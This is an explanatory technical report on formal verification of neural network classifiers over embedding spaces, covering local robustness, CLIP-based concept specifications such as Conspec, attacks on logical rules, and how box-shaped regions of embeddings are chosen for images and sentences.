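# Formal verification of neural network classifiers over embedding spaces: properties, regions and limits

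## What is proved about a classifier, and why pixels and words are hard to specify

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. This report covers classifiers, which assign an image or a sentence to one of a fixed list of classes. Most verification research deals with the raw input, usually the pixels of an image. A smaller and newer line of work deals with embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a network computes from its input before it picks a class. Researchers choose a bounded region of these vectors and either prove that a property holds at every point in the region or find a point where the property fails.

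### Scores, margin, confidence

A classifier is a function f that takes a vector x of d numbers (for a colour photograph, three per pixel) and returns k scores, one for each class. The scores, also called logits, can be any real numbers. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. A positive margin means that the class wins, and many of the proofs in this field come down to showing that a margin stays above zero. Confidence is a different number. The softmax function turns the scores s_1, …, s_k into positive values that sum to 1,

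p_c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_k)),

and the confidence is the value p_c of the predicted class. Take scores of 4 for truck, 2 for car and 1 for frog: the margin of truck is 2 and its confidence about 0.84. Adding 10 to all three scores changes neither. With more than two classes the margin does not fix the confidence, because softmax also counts the classes that came third and lower. At a margin of 2, a ten-class network can have a confidence anywhere from 0.45 to 0.88. Networks with only two classes often produce a single score s and use the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), in place of softmax. Nothing in either formula guarantees that a network with confidence 0.84 is right 84% of the time.

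Researchers often treat f as two functions applied in sequence. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) calls them the encoder and the head. The encoder maps the input to an embedding and the head maps the embedding to the scores, so f(x) = head(encoder(x)). In a typical image network, the encoder is the convolutional layers, which extract features such as edges and shapes, and the head is the fully connected layers after them. The head can be much smaller than the encoder. In the ResNet18 classifier that Mangal and colleagues analysed, the encoder turns a picture into 512 numbers, and the head is a single linear layer that turns those into ten scores. The head has 5,130 of the network's roughly eleven million parameters.

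### Queries and answers

A test runs the classifier on one input and settles the matter for that input alone. This is the reason that *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives for wanting proofs in safety-critical systems. A verification query consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a property ψ of the outputs, and the claim to prove is

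for all x in X: ψ(f(x)).

A verifier, the program that answers the query, normally searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If it finds one, it returns the counterexample and the answer SAT, because the negated property is satisfiable. If it shows that none exists, it returns UNSAT, and the property is proved. If it does neither, it returns "unknown".

A satellite fault detector is a small real-world example. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) applied the verifier Marabou to two networks, each with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The input is a histogram of friction changes in a reaction wheel (the spinning disk that turns the satellite), and the output is the urgency of a fault. Each query set a lower and an upper bound on every histogram bin, and Marabou checked whether a target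 class kept the highest score within those bounds. Marabou always reached a verdict on networks this small.

VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, keeps the property in a separate file from the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defends this separation because it lets the verifier work on the deployed network file rather than a re-encoded copy. The drawback is that ONNX, the common format for network files, still has no formal semantics.

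A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. Real tools can lack either property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, SobolBox, that samples points of the region, searches around the most promising ones, and reports the property as proved (UNSAT) if the outputs it has seen stay clear of a violation. Its developer calls those answers "high-confidence but unsound". Sound but incomplete verifiers may instead fail to prove a true property. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole region. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one may only mean that the bound is loose.

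De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that a verifier's worst-case running time is exponential, so users set timeouts, which make even a complete verifier incomplete. In one set of 60,000 queries that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN, the competition's winning tool, left 2,994 undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

A proof that an algorithm is sound does not cover bugs in the program that implements it. Eight of the thirteen competing tools gave at least one incorrect result. α,β-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, a newcomer, gave 955. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure unsoundness alone, and Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round when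 they run the network, so a verdict very close to the boundary can depend on the machine.

### Local robustness

The property that researchers check most often is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x if no small change to x alters the predicted class. If c is the class predicted at x, the formal condition is

for all x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε in every coordinate i, and all classes j ≠ c: f(x′)_c − f(x′)_j > 0.

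In other words, the margin of c stays positive throughout the ε-ball around x. Distance here is the largest change in any single coordinate (the L∞ norm), so the "ball" is a box. Longuet and colleagues note that a draft aviation standard for machine learning calls the same property "stability".

The definition doesn't require c to be the right class, so a classifier that answers "truck" to every input is locally robust everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for state-of-the-art networks trained for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one network classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255, which lets every colour value move by up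 to two of its 255 steps. Networks trained for ε = 8/255 have about 57% ordinary and 35% certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the better of two networks has 41.9% ordinary and 28.4% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255. A person would hardly notice changes this small, yet the guarantee covers fewer than half of the images in two of the three settings.

### No formula for a truck

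Local robustness is popular partly because people can state it precisely. They would like to prove that the classifier answers "truck" when the picture shows a truck, but that requires a precise definition of when a picture shows a truck. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) remarks that it is extremely hard to state precisely when a picture represents a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network.

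Specifications are hard to write for perception tasks, not for neural networks in general. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions, takes five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. A condition such as "the other aircraft is distant and slow" can be written as a few inequalities over those inputs, and the original study of the system checked ten properties of this sort. A pixel has no such meaning, since the same pixel can belong to a wheel in one photograph and to the sky in the next. A truck also remains a truck when the camera moves a metre to the left and most of the pixel values change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) argues that ε-balls do not capture the changes of shape, style or scene that a deployed model encounters.

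Mangal and colleagues found it too strong to require that a property hold for all possible images, because most vectors of pixel values correspond to no meaningful picture and failures on them are uninformative. Restricting the proof to realistic images would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to describe that set mathematically.

Text adds the problem that words are discrete. Pixel values can vary almost continuously, so a small ball around an image at least consists of similar images, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "doctor" to "dentist". A sentence can only be changed by edits such as swapping a word, dropping a letter or rephrasing the whole, and each edit may or may not preserve the meaning. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) ask whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should count as the same, and whether an image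 and a crop of it should. They leave both questions open and use the customary L∞ distance.

They used that distance to measure how far apart images of the same digit lie in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the closest pair was much further apart than 0.05 (on a scale where black and white differ by 1), the largest ε in the 2021 edition of the competition. By their account, proving local robustness at that ε around all 60,000 training images would cover 0% of the test images.

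Larger balls contain counterexamples. The conference presentation of *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives the distances for one test image of a 1. An image that the network misclassifies lies 0.2 away from it, and the closest training image lies 0.53 away, so any ball around the test image that reaches the training image also contains an error.

The choice of norm partly explains this. L∞ distance measures only the largest change in any single pixel, so shifting a pen stroke by its own width can produce a distance close to 1. But Geng and colleagues report the same mismatch for Euclidean distance. The argument still holds even though verifiers have improved a great deal since the 2022 experiment, because no verifier can prove a property on a ball that contains a counterexample. Training for robustness can push the nearest counterexample further out,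 though the CIFAR-10 figures above suggest how much this reduces accuracy.

### Stating the property over embeddings

Geng and colleagues concluded that specifications should build on what the trained network has learned. They used activation patterns (which neurons are on and which are off) as regions, and one region contained 84% of the test images of the digit 1. Specifications can also build on learned embeddings. One picks a region of embeddings and proves the property for the head alone, without including the encoder in the query.

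Training pushes the encoder to give inputs of one class similar embeddings, so a region of moderate size can contain the embeddings of many different photographs of trucks. The verification query also becomes much smaller. The gain for text is more basic, because a sentence's embedding is a vector of real numbers and so has a continuous neighbourhood, which the sentence itself lacks. The competition already includes a benchmark of this kind, safeNLP, in which the verifier checks sentence classifiers on boxes in a 30-dimensional embedding space. However, the proof is about vectors in the region, which need not be embeddings of any real image or sentence, and a real truck may have an embedding outside the region.

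A region of embeddings is also no easier for a person to read than a region of pixels, unless something connects the vectors to words. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, provides such a connection. It relies on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors a and b point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

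CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that map into the same space. OpenAI trained them on captioned images so that an image's embedding has a higher cosine similarity to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions. CLIP can therefore classify images without being trained on their classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "An image of a truck", and computes the embedding of each. The predicted class is the one whose caption embedding is most similar to the image embedding. On a ten-class set of photographs, Mangal and colleagues measured an accuracy of 98.8% for CLIP used in this way, against 96.7% for the ResNet18 whose head was trained on those classes.

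The resulting head is simple enough to analyse exactly. Let z be the embedding of the image and let u_c be the caption embedding of class c, scaled to length 1. Class c beats class j when cos(z, u_c) > cos(z, u_j). The length of z cancels from both sides, leaving z · (u_c − u_j) > 0. This inequality is linear in z, so the boundary between any two classes is flat.

Yang and colleagues use this fact to compute where a prediction changes as an image embedding moves in a direction that a caption specifies. In one example, the image shows gyoza and the caption is "A photo of triangular gyoza." The change they test is "more triangular", which bounds on pixel values cannot express. As they rotate the embedding towards the triangular end of a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction remains gyoza up to 0.77 and then becomes samosa.

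## Properties that link predicted classes to human concepts

CLIP can embed captions that describe a quality, such as "A photo of a metallic object", as well as captions that name a class, such as "An image of a truck". Mangal and colleagues used this to build Conspec, a small logical language for stating properties of image classifiers in terms of everyday concepts such as "wheels", "ears" and "metallic". For example, a user can require that wheels be more strongly present than ears in any image the classifier labels "truck".

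### The language

Conspec has two basic predicates. The predicate predict(c) is true at an input if class c alone has the highest score, so if there is a tie, it is false for every class. The strength predicate con1 > con2 is true if the input shows concept con1 more strongly than concept con2. Users combine these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and A ⇒ B is short for ¬A ∨ B.

A strength predicate has no meaning until someone decides how to measure a concept. Conspec leaves this to a concept representation map, rep, a function that assigns each concept a number for how strongly an input x shows it:

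con1 > con2 is true at x exactly when rep(con1)(x) > rep(con2)(x).

Any function that returns a number will do, even a separate neural network. Once the user has fixed rep, a classifier f satisfies a specification e over a scope B (a set of inputs) if e is true at every input in B:

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e means: for all x in B, e is true for f, x and rep.

B can be the set of all possible images, a region, or just a collection of test images.

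At any one input, the strength predicates rank the concepts. If wheels > ears and ears > tail, then wheels > tail. The ranking is only relative, so even for a photograph of an empty sky, either wheels > ears or ears > wheels is true unless the two concepts have equal strength. Conspec therefore has no direct way to state that an image contains no wheels.

The closest it comes to stating that a concept is present is a derived predicate, hasCon:

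hasCon(con) = (con > con_1) ∧ (con > con_2) ∧ … , over all other concepts.

Taken literally, this means that con comes first in the ranking, so hasCon(metallic) and hasCon(wheels) cannot both be true of the same image. Mangal and colleagues avoid the contradiction by usually comparing a concept only with those that are irrelevant to the image. Someone must then decide in advance which concepts are irrelevant, which for an unlabelled image is close to deciding what the image shows.

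### Right answers and right reasons

The position of the prediction in an implication makes a large difference to what a proof establishes. Take

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

The property requires the concept "wheels" to score higher than "ears" whenever the classifier predicts "truck", so a counterexample is an input predicted to be a truck for which ears score at least as high as wheels. Mangal and colleagues describe such properties as formal explanations, because they test whether the classifier predicts "truck" for the right reasons. The property doesn't test whether the classifier recognises trucks, because it holds automatically for any input given another class. A classifier that never predicts "truck" therefore satisfies it everywhere.

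With the prediction on the right-hand side, the property constrains the output. For a classifier with the classes cat, dog, bird, car and truck, Mangal and colleagues give the example

hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) ⇒ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car).

A counterexample to this property would be a metallic object with wheels and no ears that the network classifies as a bird. The conclusion must allow both truck and car because none of the three concepts distinguishes them. If these are the only concepts and hasCon compares metallic and wheels with ears alone, the left-hand side reduces to metallic > ears ∧ wheels > ears. The condition ¬hasCon(ears) adds nothing, since these inequalities already rank ears below the other two concepts.

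Rules of this kind are more useful for safety because they specify what the classifier must do. They also depend more heavily on the concepts. If the user's vocabulary is too limited, some bird of another class will satisfy the left-hand side and the rule will be wrong. The experiments of Mangal and colleagues, covered in a later section, deal mainly with the form predict(c) ⇒ con1 > con2.

"Right reasons" overstates what that form establishes. If the property holds, wheels outrank ears wherever the classifier predicts "truck", but the classifier may be relying on something else that accompanies wheels, such as a road. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), tests reliance directly by erasing concepts from an embedding and checking whether the prediction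 changes. One of its methods moves the embedding as little as possible while making it orthogonal to the erased concepts and preserving its projections onto the other concepts. For some images of ships, the prediction remained "ship" after the researchers had erased every concept in the vocabulary except "harbour". A classifier that depends on the harbour in this way could still satisfy predict(ship) ⇒ metallic > hairy.

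### From captions to numbers

To use Conspec with real images, one needs a rep that roughly agrees with human judgement and that a solver can handle. Mangal and colleagues take theirs from CLIP. For each concept they fill in about seventy caption templates, among them "a photo containing a {} object", "a blurry photo of a {}" and "a sketch of the {}". CLIP's text encoder turns every caption into an embedding, and the average of these is the concept vector. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and this vector:

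rep(con)(x) = cos(g_img(x), v_con), where v_con = average of g_txt(t) over all captions t for con.

Here g_img and g_txt are CLIP's image and text encoders. Each wording gives a slightly different embedding, and averaging the embeddings reduces the influence of any single wording. The templates suit nouns better than adjectives, since several produce captions like "a sketch of a metallic".

The procedure comes from *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023). Its advantage is that adding a new concept with CLIP takes only a few dozen sentences. Earlier methods for finding a concept in a network's embeddings needed a set of photographs that people had labelled as showing the concept or not.

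It seems safer to express "and" and "not" in the logic, where their meaning is exact, than in the captions. Mangal and colleagues suggest as future work that a single caption could express a compound concept such as "wheels and metallic", which would shorten the formulas. But when Moayeri and colleagues searched for images using several conditions in one caption, they got worse results than with a separate vector for each condition, because some words received more weight than others and CLIP's text encoder often ignored negations.

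### Carrying another network's embeddings into CLIP's space

So far the concept numbers describe images as CLIP encodes them. The network that Mangal and colleagues mainly wanted to verify was ResNet18, which has an embedding space of its own. They could have kept CLIP's image encoder for the concepts and used ResNet18 for the prediction, but a verifier would then have had to reason about both encoders at once. Instead they learned an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by a shift, that turns a ResNet18 embedding w into an approximate CLIP embedding z:

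z = Mw + d.

M is a 512 × 512 matrix and d a vector of 512 numbers. To find them, Mangal and colleagues ran the 21,000 training images through both encoders and minimised the average squared distance between the mapped and the true CLIP embedding,

average over x of ‖M f_enc(x) + d − g_img(x)‖²,

where f_enc is ResNet18's encoder. They did this by gradient descent, with 50 passes over the data. The strength of a concept in ResNet18's representation of an image is then cos(Mw + d, v_con).

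On test images, the map had a mean squared error of 0.963, which means little without the scale of CLIP's embeddings. Its R² was 0.786, so it reproduced about 79% of the variation in those embeddings. For some images, the lost variation is enough to change the class assigned using CLIP's captions.

Moayeri and colleagues, who introduced the map, kept it affine because a more flexible function might alter the meaning of the embeddings it translates. In the extreme case, it could learn to detect wheels by itself, and the concept numbers would describe the map instead of ResNet18. Even the affine map contains 262,656 fitted numbers, about fifty times as many as the ResNet18 head.

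There is decent evidence that simple maps of this sort carry information. Moayeri and colleagues aligned many pairs of networks and often obtained an R² above 0.6, even when the networks differed in architecture and training method. They then used the mapped embeddings for zero-shot classification, and vision transformers trained without class labels reached 85% accuracy on 17 broad categories. The maps worked less well from a space with few dimensions into one with many.

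Two facts make the construction convenient for verification. ResNet18's head and the concept numbers both depend on the image only through w, so a specification holds for all images in B exactly when it holds for all of their embeddings. Mangal and colleagues prove this by induction on the structure of the formula. The strength predicates are also linear. Let q_1 and q_2 be the vectors of con1 and con2, scaled to length 1. As with CLIP's class captions, the length of z cancels, which leaves

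(Mw + d) · (q_1 − q_2) > 0.

Each strength predicate therefore cuts ResNet18's embedding space into two halves along a flat boundary.

### Eliciting predicates from RIVAL10

Mangal and colleagues expect domain experts to supply the concepts and predicates in practice, but for their case study they derived them from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Human annotators marked each photograph for 18 attributes, which serve as the concepts. Mangal and colleagues call a concept relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. They pair every relevant concept with every irrelevant one and expect the relevant concept to be stronger. For trucks, six relevant and twelve irrelevant concepts give 72 predicates, such as wheels > wings and metallic > tail. The ten classes have 522 predicates in total.

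In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) reuse the same network, concepts and predicates, and spell out the relevant concepts.

| Class | Relevant concepts | Number of predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 72 |
| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 45 |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 56 |
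| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 65 |
| Cat | ears, coloured eyes, hairy | 45 |
| Dog | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Equine | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 65 |
| Deer | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Frog | wet | 17 |
| Bird | wings, beak, patterned | 45 |

Many of these predicates are sensible, but some are odd. "Wet" is the only relevant concept for frogs, so every frog predicate requires wetness to outrank another concept, such as coloured eyes. A tail counts as irrelevant to dogs, so ears > tail is required even for a dog photographed from behind. This is partly because the 70% cut-off treats a concept that appears in 69% of a class's images the same as one that never appears. The percentage also measures how often annotators saw a concept rather than its strength, and a concept can be in nearly every picture of a class without being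 prominent in any of them.

### Checking the predicates against test images

A proof about wheels > ears is of little use if the values being compared are unrelated to wheels and ears. Mangal and colleagues therefore validated rep statistically by computing, for each class, how often its test images satisfy each of its predicates. They call this the satisfaction probability. It would be 1 for every class and predicate if rep were ideal and the predicates were sensible. Given the predicates, the test needs only class labels, so it would work on datasets without concept annotations.

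With CLIP's own embeddings, the satisfaction probabilities for trucks were consistently high except for predicates involving "text". Results were similar for cars and the other classes, and for ResNet18's embeddings after the affine map. Mangal and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the concept numbers are of high quality.

For verification, the experiments on CLIP used a stricter filter, which kept only predicates that hold on more than 95% of the training images. This left 37 of the 72 predicates for trucks, and 32 for cars. Only 12 of the truck predicates involve text, so at least 23 of the 35 that were dropped do not. The average truck does seem to be more similar to "wheels" than to "wings" in CLIP, but a fair number of such comparisons fail on at least 5% of truck images.

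The low satisfaction probabilities for predicates involving "text" are hard to interpret, because a low value can mean that the concept vector is poor, that the predicate is unreasonable, or that the network's encoder doesn't register the concept. We can't tell which from the probabilities alone. Mangal and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of a poor rep. Hu and colleagues found low values for text > tail, text > horns and metallic > tail even among trucks that ResNet18 classifies correctly, and concluded that ResNet18 struggles to identify text. CLIP's own embeddings show the same weakness, so the concept vector is the more likely cause, or at least part of it. Moayeri and colleagues also found that most of their mapped networks were barely better than chance at recognising digits and that CLIP itself did poorly, although reading a digit is harder than noticing that a truck has writing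 on it.

Poor calibration may explain part of the weakness. Moayeri and colleagues tested how well the concept numbers predict RIVAL10's attributes and obtained an average AUROC of 0.8. AUROC is the probability that an image with the attribute scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. It compares one concept across many images, whereas a strength predicate compares two concepts in one image, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that strength predicates will hold where they should. If the cosine for "text" were 0.03 too low on every image, the AUROC for text wouldn't change, but text > tail would now fail on many trucks.

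Canizales and colleagues include a correction that should help with this. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate parts of the common space (the modality gap), so the correction subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every concept vector. Subtracting the image average also means that no concept scores higher than another on average across the dataset, apart from small effects of rescaling. The definition that Mangal and colleagues use does not include this correction.

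### Attacking a rule instead of a prediction

Proof is one use for concept rules. Another is to search for violations near a particular image, as adversarial attacks do. An adversarial attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a network change its answer. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose to look for the smallest change that makes the network break a rule, for example

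red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign.

A standard attack on a stop sign succeeds when the network no longer predicts "stop sign". The easiest way to do this may be to make the sign appear grey to the network, but that also makes "red" false, so the rule red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign still holds. An attack on the rule has to make "stop sign" false while keeping "red" and "octagonal" true. Standard attacks miss violations of the reverse rule, ¬octagonal ⇒ ¬stop sign, because the network can violate it while still correctly predicting "stop sign". This reverse rule is logically equivalent to stop sign ⇒ octagonal, so it has the same form as predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

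Dankworth and Schwalbe measure concepts differently from Mangal and colleagues, by attaching a small linear classifier for each concept to one of the network's hidden layers. They train each classifier on labelled examples while the network stays fixed, and it outputs a value between 0 and 1. They combine these values using fuzzy logic, which extends "and" from true and false to the numbers in between. Common choices for a ∧ b are the product ab, the minimum of a and b, and max(0, a + b − 1). The negation ¬a is 1 − a. If the outputs are 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.3 for stop sign, the degree of violation, red ∧ octagonal ∧ ¬stop sign, is about 0.50 with the product, 0.70 with the minimum and 0.40 with the third formula. These expressions are differentiable almost everywhere, so existing gradient-based attacks can increase the violation step by step.

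They prove that standard attacks are the special case in which the rule has no concept condition, and that adding a condition can only shrink the set of outputs that count as a success. They correctly present this as a smaller search space, but that doesn't necessarily make a successful attack easier to find. The nearest image that violates the rule can never be closer than the nearest image that merely changes the answer, and it may be much farther away.

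Dankworth and Schwalbe suspect that concepts are easier to attack than the logic connecting them to the answer. Results published earlier that year by Hu and colleagues are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues perturbed every RIVAL10 test image with a standard attack that may change each colour value by up to 8/255, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to zero. They then classified the mapped embeddings with CLIP's captions, which also gave a wrong class in 93% of the errors. This places the fault in the encoder. Most of the truck predicates, including wheels > tail, also changed, while a few, such as rectangular > horns, barely changed. In these cases the encoder turns a truck into an embedding that no longer resembles one, and the head's classification of it may be reasonable. Proving concept rules for the head alone would not prevent such attacks.

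The 2025 proposal, a position paper without experiments, raised the concern that if developers retrain a network on the images an attack finds, the concept classifiers attached to it may stop working. A follow-up under the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026), supports this concern for one small network. It reports how well five networks trained on biased data recognise concepts in German traffic signs, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection. Before retraining, the score for colour concepts was at least 0.997 in every network. After retraining, it fell to between 0.56 and 0.64 in LeNet-5, the oldest of the five designs, whether the training images came from a standard attack or from attacks on rules. The other four networks scored between 0.83 and 0.99.

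### Are concepts directions?

Everything above assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, and that an embedding shows more of the concept the more closely it aligns with that direction. Canizales and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis. It may be false for some concepts. Two concepts can be entangled, so that no direction captures one without the other, or a concept may occupy a curved or scattered region. A solver could then still prove the precise linear inequality written as wheels > ears, but the proof would not establish that the embedding shows wheels more strongly than ears.

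Mangal and colleagues raise the possibility themselves. They argue that CLIP's training enforced the assumption in its embedding space, because the training aligned images with their captions and the concept vectors come from captions.

This answer works well for concepts that captions usually mention. But people who caption a photograph of a truck write "truck" and perhaps "red", and seldom add that it is tall, rectangular and metallic, so training shaped the directions for those concepts much less directly. The answer also covers only CLIP's space. For ResNet18 the argument also needs the affine map, and the quality of such maps varies from network to network. Canizales and colleagues mapped embeddings into CLIP's space and back, and measured concepts before and after with linear classifiers they had trained on labelled images. The value for "horns" fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for ResNet18,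 and from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19, an older network with 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

Dankworth and Schwalbe object that concepts taken from language inherit its vagueness, and that CLIP may not separate terms whose visual difference is small, such as "circle" and "octagon". That difference matters a great deal for traffic signs. They also object that Mangal and colleagues read all concepts from a single layer, although simple visual features may be clearest in earlier layers and fade later on. Their own concept classifiers address both objections but need labelled examples for every concept. These classifiers are also linear, so they too assume that concepts correspond to directions. And if a rule connects a concept in an early layer to the final answer, a proof has to cover all the layers in between, which loses much of the advantage of verifying only the head.

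Mangal and colleagues also defend their method without relying on geometry. They state that their verification is sound only with respect to the chosen rep, and that they would not attempt it for a concept that CLIP represents poorly. Conspec does not require directions, so a user who distrusts them can supply a different rep, though it would probably be harder for a solver to handle. The case for a rep then depends mostly on the statistical validation, which tests it on photographs. A high satisfaction probability shows that the rep's scores usually rank concepts sensibly on images like those in RIVAL10, but it provides much less assurance about embeddings far from any photograph.

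## Choosing the region of embeddings to check

The ideal region for a property about trucks would contain the embedding of every real photograph of a truck and nothing else. Nobody can describe that region exactly, so researchers approximate it from a sample of truck photographs.

Checking the whole embedding space would avoid the need to choose a region, but almost every property would fail there. For example, ResNet18's head predicts "truck" wherever nine linear inequalities hold, one for each other class. In 512 dimensions, an embedding can move in at least 503 independent directions without changing any of the nine score differences, so the prediction stays "truck". Moving in almost any of these directions does change the value whose sign determines whether wheels > ears holds, and far enough out that value has the wrong sign. The property predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears therefore fails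 on the whole space almost regardless of what the network has learned, and the counterexample may be very far from the embedding of any photograph.

A bounded region can still include embeddings that no real truck produces, which may lead to counterexamples that never occur in practice. It can also miss embeddings that real trucks produce. Most of the constructions below make both errors.

### Cubes and bounding boxes

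Nearly all published regions are boxes, because every verifier accepts them. A box in p dimensions is the set

{w : l_i ≤ w_i ≤ u_i for i = 1, …, p}.

The simplest region is the ε-cube around a single embedding v, with l_i = v_i − ε and u_i = v_i + ε. This is the ε-ball of local robustness, applied to an embedding instead of pixels. It allows changes of up to ε in every dimension, whether or not real inputs vary that much.

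The bounds of a box can also come from a group of inputs. Suppose an encoder produces two-dimensional embeddings, and three trucks have the embeddings (2, 0.5), (3, 1) and (4, 1.5). The smallest box that contains all three is [2, 4] × [0.5, 1.5]. The embeddings lie on a straight line, since the second number rises by half as much as the first, but the box keeps only the range of each number, so it also includes points off the line. For example, its corner (2, 1.5) combines the smallest first number with the largest second one. The nearest truck embedding is one unit away, which is the full height of the box.

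Mangal and colleagues drew boxes of this kind for ResNet18 in three ways. The first, A1, uses the set D_c of all RIVAL10 images that the network classifies as c:

l_i = min of f_enc(x)_i over x in D_c, u_i = max of f_enc(x)_i over x in D_c.

This set includes images that the network misclassifies, and a single one can move a bound. If the network in the example also classified a car with the embedding (2.5, 2) as a truck, the A1 box would grow by 50%, to [2, 4] × [0.5, 2]. The second version, A2, uses only the images that the network classifies correctly, so it would keep the original box. The A2 box always lies inside the A1 box, so the violations in A2 cannot be larger than those in A1 for any network. Mangal and colleagues measured smaller violations in A2 than in A1.

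The third version, A3, splits the images of a class into groups before drawing boxes, because a network may recognise different trucks by different features. An earlier method learns a decision tree from the activations of a layer's neurons to produce patterns r_1, …, r_n, and each pattern gets its own minimum-to-maximum box around the images that match it. This produced 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes each contained a single valid input, so their lower and upper bounds were equal in every dimension, and a proof on such a box only tests one image.

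### Means and standard deviations

For CLIP, Mangal and colleagues built the box from averages. They computed the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each dimension over the training images of a class, and set

l_i = μ_i − γσ_i, u_i = μ_i + γσ_i,

with γ equal to 0.25, 1 or 2. An outlier has less influence on these bounds than on a minimum or maximum, and γ allows the user to vary the size. The amount by which CLIP could violate a property grew sharply with γ.

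In the running example, the mean is (3, 1) and the standard deviations are 0.816 and 0.408. At γ = 1 the box is [2.18, 3.82] × [0.59, 1.41], which contains only the middle truck. At γ = 2 the box contains all three trucks but is more than twice as large as the minimum-to-maximum box.

Such a region was meant to contain many embeddings of real images. This is doubtful in 512 dimensions, because an embedding must stay within the bounds in every dimension at once. If the dimensions were independent and normally distributed, the box for γ = 2 would contain 95.4% of the images in any one dimension, but only about four in 100 billion in all 512. γ would have to be about 3.2 for the box to contain half of the images. The dimensions of real embeddings are correlated, which raises these shares by an unknown amount.

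When γ = 0.25, every point in the box lies within a quarter of the images' root-mean-square distance from the mean, whatever the distribution. The box therefore covers a small area around the average car, and real cars may all lie outside it.

Mangal and colleagues checked their regions by giving the mean vector of a class to a diffusion model that generates images from CLIP embeddings. The images for "car" had recognisable features of cars. This is some evidence that the centre of the box is meaningful, but little evidence that the corners are. The evidence is also weaker because diffusion models tend to produce plausible images even from unusual embeddings.

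### One box per sentence, or per cluster

For text, a box can stand for the different ways of asking one question. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied two classifiers, one that recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?" and one that recognises medical queries. They take a sentence s, generate a set A(s) of rewordings, embed all of them and draw the minimum-to-maximum box around the results. They call it a semantic subspace:

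H({s} ∪ A(s)), where H(Y) is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all sentences in Y.

The rewordings come from three sources. Character-level rules insert, delete, replace, swap or repeat a letter ("Are you a robt?"). Word-level rules delete or repeat a word, change the word order, tense or number, or add a negation. Language models rephrase the whole sentence. The six word-level rules produce six new sentences from "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and the box encloses these and the original as seven points in a 30-dimensional space.

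The quality of the region depends on whether the rewordings keep the meaning. Adding "not" to a question can leave its topic unchanged, as in "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" But Casadio and colleagues left negation out for the medical queries because "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" are different complaints.

The average box built from word-level rewordings has almost exactly the same volume as an ε-cube with ε = 0.05, but it is wide in the directions in which rewording moves the embedding and narrow in the others. It contained somewhat more of the new rewordings than the cube did.

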